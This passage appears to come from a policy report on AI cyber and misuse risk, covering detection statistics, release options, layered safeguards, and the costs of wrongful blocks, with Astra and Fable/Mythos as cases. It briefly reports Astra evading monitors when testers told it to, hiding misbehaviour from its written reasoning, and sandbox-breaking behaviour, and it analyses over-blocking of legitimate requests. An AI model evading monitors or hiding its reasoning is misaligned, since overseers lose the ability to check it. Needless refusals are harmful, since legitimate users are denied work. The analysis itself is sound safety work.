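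The test isn't decisive, though, because a constant share of a growing total still means more break-ins, and the two datasets overlap by only eight months. Verizon also excludes crimes against individuals unless they involve a loss to an organisation, so the comparison is no reason to lower an estimate for romance scams.

Breach records leave out failed attacks, while bans reveal little about which attacks succeeded. A case reaches Verizon only if the attack succeeds, somebody notices it, and the details reach a contributor. Together, the two sources give a rough picture of attempts and successes, but dividing one by the other wouldn't give a success rate because they describe different attackers.

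### When reports double

Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model each year. The developer catches 10% of them in the first year and reports 100 cases. It then improves its detection, catches 20% in the second year and reports 200. Reports have doubled, but the number of people misusing the model hasn't changed. The calculation is simple:

actual cases = reported cases ÷ share detected

If detection had improved only from 10% to 15%, 200 reports would imply about 1,333 cases, an increase of a third. If it hadn't improved at all, they would imply 2,000. Reports can also understate growth in misuse. If attackers get better at hiding, reports may stay level while misuse doubles.

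Nobody knows what share of misuse is detected. A developer could estimate it by having its own testers imitate misuse on planted accounts and counting how many its staff catch without being told about them. If it planted 50 accounts each year, a rise from five caught to ten could easily be chance, but a rise from 50 to 100 out of 500 would be clear evidence of better detection.

Another method estimates the total number of cases by comparing two separate ways of finding them. Suppose automated filters flag 100 accounts and outside tips identify 40, ten of which the filters had already flagged. The filters caught a quarter of the accounts in the tips, so if they catch a quarter of all misuse, there are about 400 cases. But careless actors are probably easier to find by either method, so the true number could be higher.

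The same reasoning applies to the rise in Anthropic's risk scores. If better detection alone had raised the share of medium-or-higher-risk accounts from 33.5% to 56.1%, Anthropic would have become about two and a half times better at catching them, relative to low-risk accounts. That is a big change for one year, so some of the rise is probably real, but we can't tell how much without an estimate of detection rates.

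Future comparisons will be harder because Anthropic has used the study to expand its detection of techniques associated with high scores. Its next set of bans will probably involve more of these techniques even if attackers do nothing differently.

### Judging uplift in real cases

Anthropic's investigators try to judge uplift by asking how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Speed might mean the hours between first access and theft, and scale might mean the number of victims one person can handle at once. Depth is harder to define, but it is roughly how far the attacker can get into each victim's systems. Recording the three separately is useful because they affect different parts of a threat model. For example, greater scale means more attempts, while greater depth may mean a larger loss per victim.

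Judging how much AI helped an attacker requires a comparison with what the same attacker would have done at the same time without it. Investigators can't observe that case, so they have to imagine it. Suppose a gang using AI breaks into 12 companies in a month. The evidence from those break-ins would be the same whether the gang would otherwise have managed three, or would have bought ordinary hacking tools and managed nine. In the first case AI quadrupled its output, and in the second it added only a third.

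An assessor without a control group can compare the gang with its own record from before it used AI. This is the closest substitute, but the gang's members may have gained experience since then or chosen easier victims. The assessor can also compare the gang with similar gangs that don't use AI, though they may be less ambitious. An uplift trial has a proper control group, but its volunteers aren't criminals. If these comparisons give a range from a third more to four times as much, the threat model should use the whole range.

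Bans could provide a better comparison than any of these. When a developer bans an influence operation from using its model, a social media platform could measure how much the operation posts in the weeks before and after. The drop in posts would be an estimate of what that model added beyond the next best tool, which is close to the definition of uplift. It would understate what AI as a whole added if the operators switched to another model, and it could not show what a model contributed to a finished product such as Mali's surveillance platform.

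### When to revise the model

| Finding | What to check first | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| A predicted actor never appears | Whether anyone would have detected and reported one by now | Lower the number of such actors, or look for a step that stops them |
| Harm arrives by a route missing from the model | Whether AI contributed to the harm | Add the route, even after a single case |
| People use an ability heavily, but the harm doesn't grow | Whether the data covers the right victims and dates | Look for a bottleneck at a later step |
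| Reports rise sharply | Whether detection or definitions changed | Raise the number of attempts only by what remains unexplained |
| An operation continues after a ban | Whether it switched models or already had what it needed | Give the safeguard less credit |

An actor's absence from the reports is stronger evidence against a threat model when the model predicts more reports. If the model predicts ten cases a year and investigators detect a fifth of them, the assessor should expect about two reports a year. A year with none would happen by chance about 14% of the time, so it would be too early to remove the actor from the model. Three years with none would happen by chance about once in 400 times, and the assessor should conclude that either the prediction or the assumed detection rate is wrong.

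One reported case is enough to add an unexpected route to misuse to a threat model, though not to estimate how often people use it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. They used ChatGPT to help run their influence campaign, but much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by local researchers, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. A threat model in which AI replaces human writers would not have covered this operation, and a search for AI-generated articles would have missed it.

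A threat model may also need revision when no harm occurred. Google believes AI helped develop the zero-day exploit that a criminal planned to use in a wide-scale attack. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that the company's discovery may have prevented the attack. The plan wouldn't appear in loss statistics, but an assessor who had assumed that criminals couldn't yet get such exploits with AI's help would have to drop that assumption, though not change the estimated loss per attack.

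## What to do when a threshold is crossed

Developers who set capability thresholds have promised to act when a model reaches one. They can delay the model, restrict it to vetted users, release it with safeguards, or release it with no special protection against misuse of the new ability.

| Option | What it protects | What it costs legitimate users | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | All potential victims, until someone else offers an equal model | Nobody gets the benefits, including defenders | A credible sign that the model has the ability, and a list of what would end the delay |
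| Restrict to vetted users | Potential victims of strangers, while defenders get a head start | Small teams and newcomers wait or never qualify | Proof that the ability helps defenders, and that vetting and monitoring work |
| Release with safeguards | Potential victims of the misuse that the safeguards catch | Wrongly blocked requests and interrupted tasks | Measured rates of missed misuse and of wrongful blocks, preferably from outside testers |
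| Release freely | Nobody directly | Nothing | Strong evidence that the model adds little to what attackers can already get |

The options lower in the table need stronger evidence because they are harder to undo. A developer can end a delay in a day, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its parameters.

### How OpenAI released Astra

Under its own rules, OpenAI can't deploy a model at the High level until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the Critical level, it must also reduce them to that point during development. The delay to Astra therefore affected training as well as the launch.

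On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and slowed the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that the company had voluntarily informed the administration. OpenAI then required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, and many jobs stood idle until staff could move them to better-protected systems, starting with safety research. On 28 August, the company restarted a large training run it had paused.

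Astra went on general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. That gave OpenAI time to strengthen its safeguards but left everyone else very little time to fix the flaws Astra could find.

The release combined two of the other options. OpenAI gave ordinary users Astra with safeguards, and offered its most advanced hacking capabilities first to a small group of testers and later to Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) explains that Blue covers work such as code review and incident investigation, while a stricter tier, Daybreak Red, covers simulated attacks. In November, OpenAI offered a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a handful of Red customers.

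In April, OpenAI had argued for giving such tools to many vetted defenders instead of a small approved group, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. The limited initial release of GPT-6 Cyber suggests the company became more cautious as its models improved, although it planned to include all Red customers within weeks.

### How Anthropic released its Mythos-class models

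In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing. In June it released Mythos 5 to approved users and Fable 5 to everyone (Poireault, 2026, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*). Both are the same underlying model, but only Fable 5 has the strong safeguards.

Fable's safeguards block requests to simulate break-ins or write exploits, among other things. When a request is blocked, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This reduces the harm from mistaken blocks, because someone with a legitimate request gets a weaker answer rather than none.

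Within days of the June launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to suspend both models worldwide. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the government lifted the controls after 19 days. Before that, it had let a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned with a stricter safeguard to satisfy the government. Anthropic admitted that this safeguard flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

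Anthropic later loosened the safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If they are as robust and users were asking for the same things, at least 60% of the old version's cybersecurity blocks must have been unnecessary. But the safeguards could also be missing more misuse. To tell which, outsiders would need the share of harmful requests that each version blocked, which the report doesn't give.

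Restricting only the best model also gives limited protection, because other models can have much of the same ability. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while the company's less restricted Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. The safeguards on Opus 5.5 therefore matter at least as much as the vetting for Mythos.

Anthropic also offers access to Mythos that restricts what people can do with it rather than who can use it. Its business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without going through the verification programme if they use it inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks the repairs. This gives people who want to fix flaws most of the benefit, and the developer doesn't have to judge whether to trust them.

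### What each layer of safeguards does

Developers combine several safeguards because each one relies on different information. They start by training the model to refuse harmful requests. In tests designed to get past safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests were deliberately difficult, so neither figure measures how often the models refuse ordinary misuse.

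Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and can block a request or an answer. A developer can replace one without retraining the main model, which let Anthropic change Fable's protection in less than three weeks.

Account checks add information that isn't in the conversation, such as who the user is and what the account has done before. OpenAI uses them to let vetted defenders do more and to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

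Monitoring looks at longer stretches of activity and can reveal a pattern that no single request would. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all of Astra's outside work that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". This monitoring is mainly meant to stop Astra from taking unauthorised actions of its own, but it interrupts users just as monitoring for misuse would.

The last layer is for companies to share intelligence, as OpenAI did when it tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan influence operation. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a weakness in a safeguard is. At present, one company may treat a weakness as an emergency while another leaves it for the next update.

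Hypothetically, if a model refuses 90% of 1,000 harmful requests, a classifier blocks 90% of the rest, and monitoring catches half of the remainder in time to stop them, five succeed. This assumes that the layers fail independently. A harmful request worded innocently enough to get past the model will probably get past the classifier too, so the number could be much closer to 100. Developers should therefore test all the layers together rather than multiply their separate success rates.

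### How much remaining risk is acceptable

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept and then reduces the risk to that level. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it has not published a figure for "sufficiently".

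An assessor could make the judgement checkable by estimating the expected harm that would remain with safeguards in place. If a model would add $400 million of harm a year without safeguards, and the safeguards stop 95% of it, $20 million remains. If they stop only 80%, $80 million remains. A fairly small error in measuring the safeguards' effectiveness can therefore mean that the remaining harm is four times the estimate, which might easily put it over a limit set in advance.

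OpenAI did publish some evidence against its safeguards. Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found that Astra was much better than Sol at respecting security restrictions, so the risk of it acting on its own may still have fallen. But an assessor should trust monitoring that relies on the model's written reasoning less for Astra than for Sol.

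Outside tests would be more convincing than a developer's own. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called Fable's new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That is encouraging, especially since the government had just forced the model's suspension, but error rates would make it more useful. OpenAI gave an earlier cyber model to the same centre and to Britain's AISI to test its safeguards as well as its abilities. A release decision at the Critical level should rest on a published report of such outside tests.

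### When the same ability is soon downloadable

None of these layers works on an open-weight model that people run themselves. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated how long such models take to catch up. If the gap holds, anyone could download a model with Mythos Preview's hacking ability by about October or November 2026, and one with Astra's by about March or April 2027. These dates are rough because the gap is an average across tests and may differ for the skills that matter most. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman also put the gap at a few months.

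A developer's safeguards can therefore restrict access to a given ability for perhaps half a year. After that they can't stop the ability from spreading, but they still matter, because the developer usually has a better model by then, and anyone who wants the best model has to use a service with safeguards.

The argument for giving defenders more time is that they can do a lot in six months. Shao reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The kernel's developers have recently made more than a thousand fixes a month, so they could fix all 588 in less than three weeks if these were no harder than usual. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have started working on the same flaws at the same time as defenders.

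Critics of restricted access are right that it does little to stop attackers who use weaker models. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that malicious groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm". The NCSC's autumn findings support this. Those attackers used cheap models against known weaknesses, so holding back Astra would have done almost nothing for their victims.

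Restriction also helps some defenders more than others. O’Shei (2026), in a short blog post, *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that large companies get the head start while independent maintainers of open-source software are left to deal with whatever the tools discover. This is a serious problem because open-source code underpins 70% to 90% of modern software, by an estimate that OpenAI cites. OpenAI has set up a project in which experts check AI findings and help maintainers write fixes, so that small teams aren't overwhelmed by unverified reports. Anthropic has announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. These measures don't fully resolve the problem, but they address the right bottleneck, which is people's time to fix vulnerabilities.

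Restricting a model to give defenders time is worthwhile when the model's ability is new and defenders can, and do, use the time to remove the weakness it exploits. The ability to find unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems is new, defenders can fix such flaws in the time gained, and large suppliers mostly do. The ability to carry out routine break-ins is no longer new, so it does not justify a delay. A developer that restricts a model should therefore say what it expects defenders to finish before open-weight models catch up, and report whether they did.

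### Do the same tools favour defenders?

OpenAI's "defender's window" is a period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. As an example, Brockman describes asking an AI agent to assess the security of his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including a setting that would have let others forge email from his address, and it fixed them over the next hour. Few people would pay an expert to do that for a personal site, but an agent can do it cheaply for millions of them.

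He also expects longer-lasting gains. If models learn to write much safer code, new programs will contain fewer flaws. Mathematical proofs that a program behaves as intended could rule out whole classes of attack, but until now they have taken too much work for most software.

Defenders have some advantages over attackers with the same model. They have the source code and full access to their own systems, and a supplier that repairs a flaw once can protect every customer who installs the repair. These advantages are easiest to use on something like a personal website, because its owner can change anything and little happens if it breaks for an hour. A hospital has to test an update before installing it on machines that patients depend on. In the contests between AI agents in *Cybersecurity AI*, the defenders' advantage disappeared once they had to keep a service running.

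The search for flaws may also never end. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work on Firefox had left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many as the previous version. Both can be true if better models find flaws that older ones missed. Defenders would then have to repeat the search with every new model, though attackers using open-weight models would mostly be looking for flaws that defenders could have found months earlier.

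The PHP emergency of October 2026 was an early test of all this. PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit it and reported two critical flaws, which PHP's developers patched on 21 October. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would build exploits before website owners could install the patches. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limiting access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

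Defenders came out ahead in the first few days because they found the flaws first, had a repair ready, and got a lot of attention, since so many sites were at risk. The break-ins at the decoy servers show that working attacks existed, so unrepaired sites were in danger. Five days is also too short to rule out quieter attacks. Attackers would develop an exploit just as quickly for a flaw in a little-known program used by 200 water companies, but that flaw would probably get no headlines and might go unrepaired for weeks.

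AI therefore seems to favour defenders who can find flaws and install repairs quickly, but it favours attackers against everyone else, at least for now. OpenAI sells security tools, so it has an interest in telling companies to adopt AI urgently, but it also proposes requiring those who build, host and use AI to secure the systems they control. Such requirements may help slow organisations more than a better model would.

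### Who defends people against manipulation, fraud and surveillance?

The idea of a defender's window comes from software, where defenders can find and fix flaws. Manipulation, surveillance and fraud mostly exploit things that nobody can patch, such as trust, loneliness or the existence of a large database.

Social media platforms are the nearest equivalent to a security team for influence operations, since they can link fake accounts to each other and remove them. AI can help with this work, and giving platforms early access to a persuasive model could help them learn what its output looks like. Requiring proof of identity from every user would be a stronger measure, but it would also endanger dissidents who post under pseudonyms, because the platform would then hold the records that a surveillance agency wants.

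Banks can defend against fraud by delaying suspicious transfers, whether a person or a model wrote the messages. Britain's reimbursement rules also give payment companies a financial reason to stop fraud. These delays sometimes hold up honest customers' payments, such as a house deposit. A window for banks would give them time to improve their checks before live AI-generated video and low-cost AI conversation reach every gang, and they could do this without having the best model themselves.

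The argument is weakest for surveillance. Courts and privacy law are supposed to protect the people being watched, but they take months or years to act, and AI speeds up surveillance much more than it speeds up court review. Giving both sides the same model helps only a little. A journalist could use it to find out what her old posts reveal and delete them, but she can't delete copies that an agency already has. Rules that limit collection, set expiry dates and require a warrant are more useful, since a model can't analyse a record that no longer exists. But these rules have to be enforceable against the agency, or it can drop the warrant check, as happened in Mali.

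Vetted access is less effective at preventing misuse for surveillance than for cyberattack. In cybersecurity, a developer can reasonably treat a verified government agency or large company as a defender. In surveillance, a verified government agency may be the most dangerous user, so the developer also has to judge what the agency plans to do and which court can stop it.

### Who pays when safeguards are wrong

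Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards can slow or stop legitimate users' harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the action, but for software that connects to Astra directly, the task ends.

People who suffer from missed misuse usually lose more, and most have never been customers of the developer. A simple rule compares the two errors. Blocking a request makes sense when:

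chance that it is malicious × harm prevented > chance that it is legitimate × cost of a wrongful block

If a wrongful block costs $50 of someone's time and stopping a malicious request prevents $100,000 of harm on average, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being malicious. Among requests near that limit, it would block almost 2,000 legitimate ones for every malicious one. If an older model can answer in place of the blocked one, so that a wrongful block costs only $5, the limit falls to 1 in 20,000. Anthropic's arrangement for Fable therefore makes stricter blocking easier to justify.

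The same rule shows when to relax safeguards. Once criminals can download a model that lets them do 90% of the harm, blocking prevents only $10,000 of it, and the limit rises to about one in 200. Developers should then loosen safeguards on that ability and keep the strict ones for abilities that open-weight models still lack. Otherwise, safeguards that have mostly stopped working will keep blocking honest users.

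A wrongful block can cost more than $50, however. Hugging Face's staff ran into refusals while investigating the July break-in, and in a worse case the resulting delay could cost as much as the attack. Brockman advises companies to apply for vetted access before they need it. That is sensible, but a small hospital won't know to do it, so developers also need to offer a way to request emergency access and get a reply from a person within minutes.

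A researcher who is wrongly blocked knows which company to complain to and may switch to a competitor, but the victim of a scam or break-in rarely finds out which model the criminal used. Day-to-day commercial pressure therefore leads developers to block less, until a scandal or a government forces them to block more. Developers can correct for this by using planted test accounts to measure how much misuse they miss, and publishing that figure alongside the number of legitimate users they wrongly blocked.
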